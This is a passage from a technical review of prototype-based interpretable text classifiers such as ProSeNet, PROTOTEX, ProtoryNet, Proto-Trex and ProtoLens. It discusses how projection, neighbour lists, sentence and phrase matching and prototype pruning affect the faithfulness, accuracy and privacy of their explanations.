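similarity to text = similarity to prototype × exp(−r²) × exp(2(x − p)·(t − p))

The dot in the last factor means multiplying the two differences number by number and adding up the results. If the input and the text lie in unrelated directions from the prototype vector, as often happens in a space with many dimensions, this sum is close to zero and the last factor is close to 1. The similarity to the text is then about 0.66 in the example, so showing a score of 0.78 beside the text overstates the match.

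The formula also shows what retraining can repair after overwriting. The factor exp(−r²) is the same for every input, so a larger weight in the last layer cancels it. The last factor in the formula varies with the input, so one weight cannot correct for it. In the two-dimensional example, this factor made the mixed review indistinguishable from the bad one.

A large residual distance therefore makes the explanation less accurate under display-only projection and the model less accurate under replacing projection. Training terms that penalise prototypes far from every text reduce this distance, and they can do so with little increase in prediction error. In Ley and colleagues' experiments on children's stories, adding such terms raised the average similarity between prototypes and their nearest token embeddings from 0.18 to 0.99, while the error in predicting the next token rose by less than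 1%. Their larger models reached average similarities of roughly 0.94 to 1.00.

Ley and colleagues still did not overwrite the vectors. They treat a prototype as the centre of a cluster because it is meant to support a range of possible next tokens, while a token in the training data has only one observed successor. Similar reasoning applies to the text classifier in *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025), whose prototypes are also cluster centres. Wei, Fazli and Zhu group the embeddings of training sentences by k-means, a method that represents each group by its average, and label each average with the nearest sentence. They tested both keeping the averages fixed and training them further. If the averages are trained further, the builder has to find the nearest sentences again at the end, because the original labels were chosen for earlier vectors.

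Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.94 are still 0.35 apart, not far below the 0.4 in the example above. An average over all prototypes can also hide a few with large residual distances, so a user looking at one prototype needs the distance for that prototype. Xie and colleagues report an average for proto-lm on two datasets. They find it much smaller than with ProtoPNet's training objective and about equal to that of the propaganda classifier PROTOTEX.

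### Showing several neighbours

After training PROTOTEX, Das and colleagues rank the training sentences by their distance from each prototype vector, rather than tying each prototype to one text. For a new input, they retrieve the training sentences nearest to the prototypes that matter most to the prediction. The builder can choose how many sentences to show.

A list of neighbours helps the user work out what a prototype represents, because features the neighbours do not share are probably incidental. In the two-dimensional example, the three nearest reviews are "the waiter was rude", "good food but slow service" and "bad food and slow service". All three describe poor service, but rudeness appears in only one, and opinions of the food differ.

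One prototype in Ley and colleagues' language model seems to represent the phrase "a sense of" and the kind of noun that follows it. The prototype is active in a passage about an arts programme that "aims to build a sense of" something. That passage alone could suggest a prototype about arts education, but another of its nearest contexts ends in "cultivates in each student a sense of", and the tokens it promotes include "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership". Both contexts are about education, so a third or fourth neighbour from another field would help to settle whether education matters.

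A list of neighbours can also reveal that a prototype has no clear meaning. When Ming and colleagues revised ProSeNet after a user study, they looked up the sentences around each prototype that had led to a wrong answer. If the neighbours expressed inconsistent sentiments, they deleted the prototype. If the neighbours agreed but the displayed sentence represented them badly, they chose a better one from the neighbours. They could not have told these two cases apart by looking only at the nearest sentence. They replaced 13 prototypes and deleted 5, and accuracy stayed about the same after further training.

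The distances in a list show how much the choice of a single text matters. Xie and colleagues describe a prototype as a distribution over the training data in which each text's share is inversely proportional to its distance from the prototype. For the four reviews in the two-dimensional example, the shares are 33% for "the waiter was rude", 32% for "good food but slow service", 23% for "bad food and slow service" and 12% for "the waiters were lovely". Showing only the first review would leave out two thirds of the distribution. The shares are based on distance and do not measure how much each text influenced the model during training.

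The nearest neighbours are the clearest members of a cluster, but a prototype also affects inputs much farther away, which may look quite different. A builder could add a few texts from farther out, for example with similarities near 0.6 and 0.3, so that users see where the resemblance starts to weaken. This makes the display longer, and five prototypes with five neighbours each already come to 25 texts. Das and colleagues showed participants in their study only the nearest sentence for each of five prototypes.

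### A prototype for the absence of something

Some classes, such as sentences without propaganda, have no typical member. A sentence counts as propaganda because it contains a technique such as loaded language or exaggeration, but sentences without propaganda have only the absence of these techniques in common. About 65% of the news sentences that Das and colleagues used contain no propaganda.

PROTOTEX represents all sentences without propaganda by one negative prototype and uses the other 19 of its 20 prototypes for propaganda. Training alternates between the two classes. In one phase it moves the prototypes towards training sentences of their own class, and in the next it adjusts the encoder so that sentences move closer to their nearest prototype. After training, Das and colleagues matched each validation sentence with its nearest prototype. Sentences without propaganda matched only the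 negative prototype, and those with propaganda matched only the others.

The negative prototype seems to help accuracy. Das and colleagues report macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and averages the result over the two classes. A simpler version without a negative prototype scored 0.62. The full model scored 0.75, the same as its encoder with an ordinary classifier. The simpler version also lacked the alternating training, so the negative prototype may not account for the whole gain.

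Projection always finds a nearest training sentence for this prototype, but that sentence might report the date of a committee meeting. If the input is about a football match, the user will look for a resemblance between football and committees, when the only relevant one is that neither sentence contains propaganda. A list of neighbours makes it easier to see that the topics are unrelated, but it does not state that the shared feature is the absence of propaganda. A written label such as "no propaganda technique found" would be clearer. The display could also include the input's distances to the nearest propaganda prototypes, to show how close it came to the other class.

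Das and colleagues explained each prediction to study participants with five prototypes. Because the model has only one negative prototype, at least four of the five sentences must come from propaganda prototypes, even when the prediction is "no propaganda". In that case, these sentences support the prediction by being far from the input. Users who expect the examples to resemble the input will take them as evidence of propaganda unless the display explains this.

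### When several prototypes share a text

Two prototypes can have the same nearest training text, in which case the user sees one example twice. Ming and colleagues found that near-duplicate prototypes often appeared once a model had more than two or three times as many prototypes as classes.

Xie and colleagues studied duplicate prototypes in proto-lm, using two collections of film reviews and 1,000 prototypes, 500 for each of two classes. They varied a setting called K. During training, each text pulls K prototypes of its own class closer and pushes K prototypes of other classes away. They counted a prototype as unique if no other prototype projected onto the same text. The share of unique prototypes was highest at K = 1 and fell sharply as K rose, while accuracy increased slightly.

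The reason is easiest to see at K = 500, where every text pulls all 500 prototypes of its class. The mean of a set of embeddings is the point with the smallest average squared distance to them, so this part of the training objective draws all 500 prototypes towards the same place. The other parts can keep them somewhat apart, but many will still be close enough to share a nearest text. The slight gain in accuracy suggests that the classifier can still work well with redundant prototypes, but they are much less useful to a user who wants an overview of what the model has learned.

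Neighbour lists can also overlap. Das and colleagues took the five nearest training sentences for each of their 20 prototypes and found only 17 different sentences out of a possible 100. After they added instance normalisation, which rescales the distances to a common average and spread before the model uses them, the number rose to 88. Macro-F1 also rose, from 0.69 to 0.75, so here, unlike in proto-lm, more varied prototypes came with better predictions.

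ProSeNet penalizes prototypes that are closer together than a threshold, which Ming and colleagues set to 1 or 2. This keeps the vectors apart, but two prototypes can still display the same text. For example, with a threshold of 1, two vectors on opposite sides of a review, each 0.5 away from it, are 1 apart and incur no penalty. If no other review is nearer to either vector, both prototypes will display that review.

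When two prototypes share a nearest training text, the right way to handle them depends on the type of projection. Replacing projection makes their vectors identical, so they always have the same similarity to the input, and the builder can merge them by adding their weights without changing any prediction. After display-only projection, the vectors still differ, so the same sentence may appear twice with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5, which looks like an error. Merging the pair would change the model, so it is better to show a different neighbour for one of them, along with its residual distance. Hong and colleagues, whose model overwrites its prototypes every ten epochs, remove redundant ones after training according to how often they are active.

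### Which part of the text matters

A whole text can represent its vector exactly and still be a poor explanation. Friedrich and colleagues give the example input "I really like the good food and kind service here." The prototype that contributes most to the prediction is a short review that praises someone called Oliver, a "great hidden gem" and "great friends great times", but mentions neither food nor service. It contributes 4.20 to the class score, while the next prototype, which praises both the food and the service, contributes 2.55.

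This model uses replacing projection, so the prototype vector is the review's embedding and the residual distance is zero. The user still cannot tell whether the model responds to the exclamation marks, the repeated "great" or the general enthusiasm.

The longer a prototype is, the harder it is to tell why an input matched it. One of the same model's negative prototypes is a four-sentence complaint about the delivery, staff, food and prices. An input about prices alone may match it because both mention prices or merely because both are negative. Most published examples are easier to read than many real documents would be, because Friedrich and colleagues removed texts longer than 40 tokens and ProSeNet's restaurant reviews were also short. If a system displayed complete insurance claims or medical reports, the relevant passage could be one sentence in several pages.

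A list of the training texts nearest to a prototype narrows down which feature the prototype might represent, since a feature that all the texts share is a better candidate than one that appears in only one of them. But long texts from the same source share many features, including their layout and standard phrases, so the list may leave several candidates.

### Exposing the training data

Projection shows users the training data itself. The 2025 review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* warns that explanations by example can breach privacy when they reveal data points. A text can do this directly by naming someone. Two of the ten Yelp prototypes that Friedrich and colleagues print for their SBERT model name a member of staff, and one calls the person "a poor excuse for a customer representative". Those reviews were already public, but a company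 that trained the same model on internal complaints would show such sentences to everyone who used the classifier. The presence of a text in the training data can also be sensitive, for instance if the data come from the patients of one clinic.

Prototypes have an advantage over some other explanations by example because they can limit how many training texts users see. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) examines a method that releases the training points with the most influence on each prediction. These can differ from one input to the next, so a person who submits many inputs may collect many training points. A classifier with 100 prototypes and one fixed text for each can reveal at most 100 texts, and the builder can read them all before release. Showing five neighbours for each prototype raises the limit to 500.

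Deleting names from a displayed text changes its embedding, so under replacing projection the residual distance is no longer zero. The builder can run the edited text through the encoder and either report the new distance or overwrite the vector again and retrain the last layer. The builder can also search only texts whose authors have agreed to publication, but the nearest text in this smaller pool will usually be farther away.

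A prototype's text need not come from the training data. In a test on Yelp reviews, Friedrich and colleagues replaced a rambling complaint about customer service with a sentence they wrote themselves, "They offer a bad service." The model used the new sentence's embedding as the prototype vector, so the displayed text still matched the prototype exactly. Accuracy went from 93.64% to 93.79%. They replaced only one of ten prototypes, on an easy task, so a builder who rewrote all of them would have to measure accuracy again. For private data, rewriting offers a way to keep a prototype readable without showing anyone's words.

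## Matching sentence by sentence in longer documents

Whole reviews are readable prototypes only if they are short. ProSeNet's experiments used reviews of fewer than 25 words. In *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectories*, Hong, Wang and Baek (2023) measured the share of texts that short in six collections of online reviews. It was 66% for Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, but only 9% for Yelp and 0.2% for IMDb.

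Longer reviews often mix several opinions, so a match between two whole texts is hard to follow. Long texts also slow down ProSeNet's training, because the computation required grows with the square of the text's length, according to *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024).

Hong and colleagues' model, ProtoryNet, matches each sentence of the input to a prototype, and the prediction depends on the sequence of prototypes.

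### How ProtoryNet classifies a review

The model processes a review in five steps:

1. It splits the review at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, converts the words to lower case and removes the punctuation.
2. An encoder turns each sentence into an embedding of 512 numbers, without seeing the other sentences.
3. The model measures the distance d from each sentence to each of 200 prototype vectors and converts it into a similarity, exp(−d/10).
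4. For each sentence, it keeps the highest similarity and sets the other 199 to zero. The prototype that remains is the sentence's active prototype.
5. An LSTM reads the results in sentence order, and a few further layers turn its output into a prediction.

Training by gradient descent needs functions that change smoothly, so the fourth step approximates picking the maximum. The model multiplies the similarities by a million and applies softmax. Suppose a sentence is at a distance of 1.00 from one prototype and 1.05 from another. The similarities are 0.905 and 0.900, and the multiplication widens the gap between them to about 4,500. Softmax then gives the first prototype a share of almost exactly 1 and the second a share of almost exactly 0. Multiplying these shares by the original similarities leaves 0.905 for the first prototype and nothing for the second.

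For a ten-sentence review, the LSTM therefore receives ten active prototypes with one similarity each, instead of 2,000 similarities. When Hong and colleagues let the LSTM use all the similarities, accuracy was 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points higher, with an average gain of 0.75 over the six collections. Limiting the explanation to one prototype per sentence therefore loses little accuracy.

Each prototype vector starts as the embedding of a sentence near the middle of a cluster. The prototypes then get their words through a method that replaces projection onto single training sentences.

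### The trajectory on the screen

Once training is complete, Hong and colleagues run each prototype sentence through the whole model as if it were a one-sentence review. The output is the prototype's sentiment score, from 0 for negative to 1 for positive. A user then sees the input's sentences, their active prototypes and a line that plots the scores in order, which Hong and colleagues call a trajectory. Here is one of their examples, a positive restaurant review:

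| Input sentence | Active prototype | Score |
|---|---|---|
| This place is fantastic | I love this place | 0.972 |
| Impeccable service, great atmosphere and outstanding food | The steak was cooked perfectly and the crabcake was a good size | 0.962 |
| Yes, it's pricey but well worth it. | If I want to spend that kind of money, I'll go somewhere … | 0.028 |
| I've been here a couple of times and it never disappoints | I love this place | 0.972 |

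The line starts near the top, drops almost to zero at the third sentence and returns to the top. A restaurant owner can see at once that a satisfied customer mentioned the price, which a whole-text prototype might not show.

A single line works only for two opposite classes, so in a task with four classes, each prototype gets four scores. For example, a prototype sentence about a species of lizard scores 0.986 for "Animal" and less than 0.02 for "Person", "Building" and "Natural Place".

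### Accuracy for short and long texts

Hong and colleagues tested two versions of ProtoryNet. The first trains the encoder with the rest of the model, and the second keeps a pretrained encoder fixed. The second version trains about 68,000 parameters, compared with more than 256 million for the first. The table compares both with ProSeNet and with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that has no prototypes. The last column gives the number of prototypes the first version needs to keep its accuracy.

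| Reviews | DistilBERT | ProtoryNet, trained encoder | ProtoryNet, fixed encoder | ProSeNet | Prototypes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (films) | 93.1% | 91.4% | 87.1% | 86.3% | 8 |
| Amazon (products) | 94.0% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 87.5% | 14 |
| Yelp (businesses) | 96.7% | 96.2% | 94.1% | 93.2% | 15 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (films) | 90.3% | 88.1% | 77.1% | 86.9% | 23 |
| Hotels | 97.6% | 96.1% | 94.9% | 93.0% | 7 |
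| Steam (games) | 95.5% | 92.4% | 87.6% | 83.4% | 17 |

With a trained encoder, ProtoryNet beats ProSeNet by 4.3 points on average and trails DistilBERT by 1.9. The lead over ProSeNet may come as much from the encoder as from matching by sentence, because ProtoryNet starts from a large pretrained transformer while ProSeNet's encoder in this comparison was a small LSTM. With a fixed encoder the lead is smaller, and on Rotten Tomatoes ProtoryNet loses by almost ten points. The fixed version also does slightly worse on both film collections than a classifier that only counts words.

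Results split by text length are more useful for choosing a unit. On texts of fewer than 25 words, ProSeNet matched or beat the fixed version in five of the six collections. On short Yelp reviews, it scored 94.3%, against 86.3% for ProtoryNet. On longer texts, ProtoryNet was ahead in five of the six collections, by 0.8 to 3.3 points. ProtoryNet is probably weaker on short reviews because its LSTM receives only one prototype and one number for a one-sentence review, and every other detail of the sentence is lost.

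Whole texts are therefore a reasonable unit for tweets or one-line comments. For longer documents, sentences are easier to compare, and on this evidence matching by sentence does not make the classifier less accurate.

### From 200 prototypes to about 20

Most of ProtoryNet's prototypes are unnecessary. In the Amazon model, 92 of the 200 were never active on the validation data, while one was active for more than 40% of the sentences. Hong and colleagues removed every prototype that was active for less than 0.5% of sentences, which left 14. They then retrained the LSTM and the layers after it, keeping the encoder and the remaining prototypes fixed, and accuracy stayed at 91.8%. Starting with 100 or 400 prototypes produced a similar pattern.

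They suspect that the surplus comes from a training penalty on prototypes that are too close together. Once a few prototypes cover the data, the penalty pushes the others away from all the sentences. A builder can therefore start with many prototypes and remove the unused ones later.

The 15 prototypes of the Yelp model fit on half a page, so a reviewer can read all of them before release. But pruning can make individual matches less convincing, because a sentence whose prototype was removed is matched to the nearest one left. None of the 15 is about good service, which may be why the sentence about impeccable service appears beside one about steak and crabcake. Both are positive, so the mismatch has little effect on classification, and an accuracy test will not detect it. A builder could also track the average similarity between sentences and their active prototypes, and stop pruning when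 it falls noticeably.

### How the LSTM uses the sequence

The trajectory shows what goes into the LSTM but not what the LSTM does with it. The prediction doesn't have to follow the average score or the line's general height, though users may assume it does. In an earlier manuscript, Hong and colleagues print a review that the model misclassified. The review begins "Don't go", reports new car trouble after an $800 bill and ends "Unbelievable!". The three active prototypes have scores of 0.005, 0.198 and 0.683, which average 0.30, yet the model predicts "positive".

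The sentiment scores are added for the display and are not used in the calculation. The LSTM receives the identity of each active prototype and its similarity to the sentence. When Hong and colleagues averaged the scores and compared the result with a threshold, they classified 80.2% of Yelp reviews and 60.2% of IMDb reviews correctly, compared with 96.2% and 91.4% for the full model.

They conclude that the position of a sentiment in the text matters. But their experiment cannot isolate position, because averaging also discards which prototype was active and how similar it was. A decision tree given the scores of up to ten sentences in order reached only 92.3% on Yelp, so order alone does not close the gap.

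Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki ran a more direct test by shuffling the sentences given to ProtoSemImage, whose prototypes store several sentences in order. On ordinary product reviews, shuffling changed accuracy by only 0.3 points. They then built a task that depends on order by joining documents about two different topics and using the first topic as the label. Every document had a counterpart with the halves swapped. ProtoSemImage scored 83.7%, and shuffling reduced this to 40.7%.

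Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki put chance at 20% because there are five topics, but a model that recognised both topics and ignored their order could still score 50% by getting one document in each pair right. The model scored 83.7%, well above both figures, so it uses order when the task requires it. Ordinary reviews seem to require it much less, at least for ProtoSemImage. A builder who uses an LSTM can shuffle test reviews in the same way and count how many predictions change.

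In the final version of the paper, Hong and colleagues summarise the LSTM with an automaton, a diagram in which each active prototype leads from one state to the next until the last state gives a prediction. For the Yelp model, the automaton's predictions agree with the LSTM's on 91.4% of reviews. The automaton also helps explain the model's error on a negative review that calls a shrimp dish under-seasoned and then describes the service and atmosphere as great in general. The review's sentences match two prototypes, a complaint about burgers and "I love this place", and the automaton shows that the model treats this sequence as a change from negative to positive.

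The automaton is a useful supplement to the trajectory but not a replacement for the LSTM. It disagrees with the LSTM on 8.6% of reviews, more than twice the full model's error rate. The paper's summary of the automaton's rules is even less exact. It says that two positive reviews match because they start with a very positive prototype, but a negative review that begins "I used to LOVE this place" also starts with one.

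### What a single match loses

The encoder reads each sentence alone, so it cannot use the neighbouring sentences to work out what a word means. "Unbelievable!" expresses outrage after an $800 repair bill and delight after a good meal. In the car review it matched "but eh", a prototype with a mildly positive score. Pronouns and irony cause the same problem, as when "It was perfect" follows an account of a cold dinner. The LSTM can learn that praise after a complaint is sometimes sarcastic, but it cannot recover words that the match left out.

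A builder could also give the encoder the neighbouring sentences, but the display would then have to show each prototype sentence with its neighbours.

Some sentences match prototypes that lack words essential to their meaning. The active prototype for "I used to LOVE this place" is "I love this place", with a score of 0.972, although the customer has stopped loving it. The next sentence complains about the service, so the model still has evidence for the right answer. The capital letters in "LOVE" have no influence because the model converts the text to lower case before encoding it. If the screen shows the original spelling, users may think the capitals contributed to the match.

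A sentence with two opinions gets only one prototype. "Yes, it's pricey but well worth it" is praise on balance, but it is matched to a complaint about spending money, with a score of 0.028. The user does not see whether a positive prototype was a close second.

Showing the second-best prototype would reveal when the choice was close, but users might think it affected the prediction. In ProtoryNet it has no effect, even if its similarity is 0.900 and the best prototype's is 0.905. A display could label it "almost matched, not used".

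### Adding up the sentences

Wei and colleagues remove the hidden step by replacing the LSTM with a sum in ProtoSurE, a model trained to imitate a large language model's labels. It splits the text at the same punctuation marks as ProtoryNet, multiplies each sentence's similarities by class weights and adds up the results. In their hotel example, a sentence about a spotless room contributes 0.87 to the positive score (0.92 times 0.95), one about helpful staff 0.70 and one about breakfast 0.45, for a total of 2.02.

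The example shows only the largest contribution from each sentence, so part of the sum is missing, as in ProSeNet's display. Wei and colleagues recommend 20 to 40 prototypes, and with that many, the small contributions left out could together outweigh the three shown.

A sum is also the same in any order, so it cannot distinguish praise followed by a complaint from a complaint followed by praise. Wei and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the assumption that each sentence makes sense alone. ProtoSurE agreed with the language models' labels in 89.6% of cases on average. In the rest, its explanation supports a different answer from the one the language model gave.

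### Cutting sentences at commas

Some documents need several labels. A hotel review may need both "Food" and "Pricing & Value", and one sentence may mention both. ProtoSiTex, a model by Nareti and colleagues, cuts sentences at commas and semicolons and links each piece to its nearest prototype. It then gives the document every label that at least one piece supplies. It splits "The view was breathtaking, but the staff was rude" into two pieces and matches each separately, whereas ProtoryNet would match the whole sentence to one prototype.

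On about 3,000 hotel reviews with eight possible labels, ProtoSiTex reached a macro-F1 of 87.2, compared with 62.6 for ProtoryNet. ProtoSiTex's encoder, RoBERTa-large, also scored 87.2 with an ordinary classifier, so using smaller pieces did not lower the score but probably isn't why ProtoSiTex beat ProtoryNet. ProtoryNet's balanced accuracy in this test was 50%, no better than guessing, which suggests it was poorly suited or poorly adapted to the task.

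The display also leaves out part of ProtoSiTex's calculation. For each new document, an attention mechanism combines the prototype with all the document's pieces, and the model predicts the prototype's labels from the result. The display can therefore show the same prototype snippets for two documents that receive different labels. Nareti and colleagues call the model "semi-interpretable" because of such hidden steps.

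Punctuation doesn't reliably mark where one opinion ends and another begins. A sentence in one hotel review praises a spacious room and a view of a valley and waterfalls without using a comma. ProtoSiTex treated it as one piece and labeled it only for rooms, missing the label for location. Cutting "Yes, it's pricey but well worth it" at the comma would separate only the "Yes". A single strong word can also dominate a short piece, as when ProtoSiTex classified "i love ur angry comments" as anger. In *ProtoLens*, Wei and Zhu let the model choose the span by looking for the part of the text relevant to each prototype.

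## Cutting the displayed text down to phrases

Instead of cutting at punctuation, some models shorten a prototype, or the part of the input that it matches, to a few words.

A model can compute a phrase's vector in two ways. It can encode the phrase alone, so the vector depends only on the words in the phrase. It can also encode a longer text containing the phrase and take the contextual embeddings of the phrase's tokens. Those embeddings carry information from surrounding words that are not in the displayed phrase.

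The review "I can't say the service was great" contains the phrase "the service was great". If the model encodes the phrase alone, the result is much like that for any other praise of service. If it takes the phrase's four token embeddings from the full review, they can reflect the words "can't say", so the phrase may work well as a negative prototype. The user then reads "the service was great" as a reason for a negative prediction. *Learning to Select Prototypical Parts for Interpretable Sequential Data Modeling* (Zhang, Gao and Ma, 2023) describes a more general form of this problem, in which prototype models usually compare encoded vectors, and explanations based on those vectors can differ noticeably from the original input.

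### Deleting words and encoding the rest

In ProSeNet, Ming and colleagues encode the shortened text again. During projection, they look for the subsequence of a training text that is nearest to the prototype vector. A subsequence is the text with any of its tokens deleted and the rest kept in order. They then replace the prototype vector with the subsequence's embedding, so the deleted words don't influence it.

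Testing every subsequence would take too long. Each token can stay or go, so a text of 20 tokens has 2²⁰ subsequences, about a million, and the encoder would have to process them all. Ming and colleagues use beam search, which follows only the most promising candidates:

1. Find the three training texts nearest to the prototype vector.
2. Delete one token from each text in every possible way and encode the results.
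3. Keep the three results nearest to the prototype vector.
4. Repeat the deletions on those three, and so on.
5. Choose the subsequence with the smallest distance.

The number of candidates to encode grows with the beam width times the square of the text's length, which gives an estimate of 3 × 20² = 1,200 for 20 tokens. The exact number is 3 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 630, about half the estimate, because the texts get shorter in each round. At that length, 100 prototypes need 63,000 encodings, about as many as the restaurant classifier has training reviews. Ming and colleagues also classify proteins, and their unshortened protein prototypes average 274.5 amino acids. A single prototype of that length needs about 113,000 encodings.

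The two-dimensional example shows what deletion can achieve. Projection onto whole texts moved the prototype vector from (0.10, −0.52) to the vector for "the waiter was rude", so a mixed review and a bad one looked equally similar to the prototype. A beam search also starts from the second-nearest review, "good food but slow service". Suppose the encoder places that review's best subsequence in each round as follows.

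| Deleted token | Remaining text | Food | Service | Distance from the prototype vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | good food but slow service | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.51 |
| good | food but slow service | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.08 |
| but | food slow service | 0.1 | −0.55 | 0.03 |
| food | slow service | 0.0 | −0.7 | 0.21 |

The search chooses "food slow service". Overwriting the prototype vector with the phrase's embedding gives a similarity of 0.78 to the mixed review and 0.61 to the bad one, almost the same as before projection (0.77 and 0.61). Subsequences add some embeddings between those of whole texts, which are few and far apart, so overwriting can move the vector less. But the phrase is harder to read. A user might think the food was slow to arrive, and nothing indicates that the original review praised the food.

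Shortening reduced the average prototype length from 20.1 tokens to 15.1 on Yelp and from 274.5 to 130.7 on proteins. Ming and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy on either dataset. Fifteen tokens is still closer to a sentence than to a phrase, and the scoring rule may be the reason. Ming and colleagues say they prefer shorter prototypes, but their formula for choosing a subsequence contains only the distance, even though the sentence below it defines a symbol for the subsequence's length. The patent application for the method, *System and Method for Interpretable Sequence and Time-Series Data Modeling* (Xu, Ren and Ming, 2020), claims a beam search that selects a candidate substantially equal to the prototype vector, and that claim does not mention length either.

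A search that minimises only distance deletes a word only when the deletion brings the embedding closer to the prototype, so it keeps many words that make little difference. A builder who wants phrases can add a penalty for each remaining token. With a penalty of 0.2, "slow service" in the example scores 0.21 + 0.4 = 0.61, which is better than the 0.03 + 0.6 = 0.63 for "food slow service" because lower scores win. The shorter phrase is clearer, but overwriting the prototype vector with its embedding moves the vector by 0.21 instead of 0.03, so the builder should measure accuracy again.

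Deletion can also produce fragments. One of the shortened prototypes that Ming and colleagues print keeps "wo n't", the two tokens of "won't", but drops the verb that followed. Participants in their user study saw the complete sentence with the kept words in capitals, so they could read the deleted words to fill such gaps. The study therefore did not test whether people understand the fragments by themselves.

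### Cutting off the end of a text

A simpler way to shorten a prototype is to cut off its end. Friedrich and colleagues offer this in iProto-Trex, a version of their classifier that lets users edit its prototypes. The program removes whatever goes beyond two sentences or 15 tokens. To limit changes in meaning, it keeps the cut only if the embeddings of the shortened and original texts have a cosine similarity above a threshold, initially 0.8. Two of the ten Yelp prototypes stayed whole because cutting them would have changed their sentiment too much.

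The other eight show how crude the rule is. One customer complains of being seated half an hour late, and the shortened text ends with "didn't get our entree for", omitting the length of the wait and the next sentence, "The service was terrible." In another prototype, "I will not ever come back to this place" is cut to "I will". The similarity threshold does not prevent this, since the earlier sentences of the complaint can keep the embedding close to the original. A cosine similarity of 0.8 also allows vectors of length 1 to be 0.63 apart, which is not a small change.

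The shortened text seems to match what the model uses. For the input about good food and kind service, the similarity of one shortened prototype rises from 0.90 to 0.92 and that of another falls from 0.79 to 0.76, while a prototype that the program left whole stays at 0.84. This indicates that the model encodes the shortened texts again and uses their embeddings as prototype vectors.

Shortening the prototypes and retraining the last layer changes the explanation for that input considerably. The review praising Oliver, which mentions neither food nor service, originally contributed the most, 4.20. It is now outside the top four, so it contributes at most 0.52, and a prototype that praises both food and service comes first with 4.22. Because the weights changed as well as the texts, the shorter wording may not be the main cause. Such a change does not show up in accuracy, which stayed at 93.64%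 in a separate test that shortened one prototype.

A builder could improve the rule by cutting only between sentences, encoding each possible excerpt, and showing the one closest to the original embedding, wherever it occurs in the text. In the example of the late table, this might be the four-word sentence at the end, which the existing rule always discards.

### Taking token embeddings from a longer text

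Friedrich and colleagues also built a word-level version of Proto-Trex, which does not encode phrases again. In their experiments, each prototype represents four tokens. The encoder processes the whole input to produce an embedding for every token, and the model selects the four that best match the prototype.

Friedrich and colleagues use texts of up to 40 tokens, and four tokens can be chosen from 40 in 91,390 ways. They tested two ways to reduce this number. The first is a sliding window, which considers only runs of four neighbouring tokens. A 40-token text contains 37 such runs. The second adds an attention layer, which scores the tokens and keeps the top eight. Four tokens can be chosen from these eight in 70 ways, and they need not be neighbours.

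| Selection method | Candidates in a 40-token text | BERT | GPT-2 | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 37 | 92.10% | 95.32% | 92.71% |
| Attention, then sets of four | 70 | 89.66% | 94.16% | 91.09% |

The percentages are balanced accuracies on Yelp. Windows score higher with all three encoders and produce readable phrases. A window can skip tokens at regular intervals to cover a longer stretch of text, but the main experiments did not use this option.

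The attention layer tended to select punctuation and stop words, which are common words such as "the" and "of". Friedrich and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the embeddings of these tokens depend especially on context. For instance, the embedding of a full stop can contain information about the sentence before it, so it may be useful for classification. But showing a user only the full stop doesn't explain the classification.

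Windows have the same problem, though it is less obvious. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that the token embeddings contain information from the wider text and that this information is hard to display. In BERT it can come from either side of a token, but GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its embeddings can reflect only what came before. One GPT-2 prototype comes from a review that praises the ribs and the creamed corn and ends with "Excellent service too!!". The embeddings of those last words can carry information about the ribs and the corn.

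This model's display shows the complete training review and colours the prototype's tokens. This is safer than printing four words alone, because the user can see the words that may have influenced the embeddings, though not which ones did. A builder can estimate the influence of the surrounding words by encoding the coloured phrase by itself and comparing the new token embeddings with the old ones. If they differ greatly, the phrase depends on its context and should not appear without it.

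Projection that replaces these prototypes with embeddings from the training texts worked poorly, although Friedrich and colleagues give no figures. One likely difficulty is that all four embeddings must come from one place in one training text, and there may be no text that closely matches all four.

With display-only projection, word-level prototypes were more accurate than the ordinary classifier in six of nine comparisons across three encoders and three datasets, and the largest loss was 2.5 percentage points. Whole-text prototypes lost up to 13 points when training embeddings replaced their vectors. These results don't show that phrases are more accurate than whole texts, because the two sets of results use different encoders and different kinds of projection.

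Hidden context disappears if the encoder cannot pass information between distant words. A simple convolutional network gives each word a fixed vector and computes a phrase's vector from a window of, for example, three words. The phrase has the same vector wherever it occurs, so a prototype made from it depends only on words the user can see. Sentiment classifiers with such prototypes can be about as accurate as ordinary convolutional networks. However, a "not" four words before the phrase is outside the window and cannot affect its vector.

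### Choosing a span for each prototype

ProtoLens combines a search through the whole text with a second encoding of the part it finds. Instead of using a fixed length, it chooses a separate span of the input for every prototype. In the version that Wei and Zhu published in 2025, it works as follows:

1. The model divides the input into n-grams and encodes each one by itself.
2. It measures the cosine similarity of every n-gram to the prototype, which gives a row of similarities along the text.
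3. A small neural network converts this row into several bell curves. Each has a centre μ, a width σ and a weight.
4. The model takes the curve with the largest weight and cuts out the span from μ − σ to μ + σ.
5. It encodes this span and measures the span's similarity to the prototype.
6. Logistic regression multiplies the similarities by their weights and adds up the results.

The bell curves form a Dirichlet process Gaussian mixture model, which does not require a fixed number of curves. Each curve takes a fraction of the weight left over by the curves before it. If the fractions are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, so later curves can have weights near zero when they are not needed.

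The network places a centre by multiplying an output between 0 and 1 by the number of n-grams. In a text with 40 n-grams, an output of 0.3 puts the centre at position 12. A width of 2 then gives a span from position 10 to 14. If the n-grams overlap and each has five words, these five positions cover nine words.

Wei and Zhu tried n-grams of one, three, five, seven and nine words, and five gave the best accuracy on all three datasets tested. They suggest that shorter n-grams contain too little context and longer ones too much noise. But one of their printed spans, "highly entertaining flick", has only three words, so either it comes from a model with smaller n-grams or the positions refer to single words. A builder should make sure the display contains exactly the words encoded in step 5.

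Finding the spans takes more computation than encoding a text once. A 200-word review has 196 overlapping five-word n-grams, and 40 prototypes add up to 40 spans. The encoder therefore runs up to 236 times, though each run processes only a short piece of text.

#### Spans with soft edges

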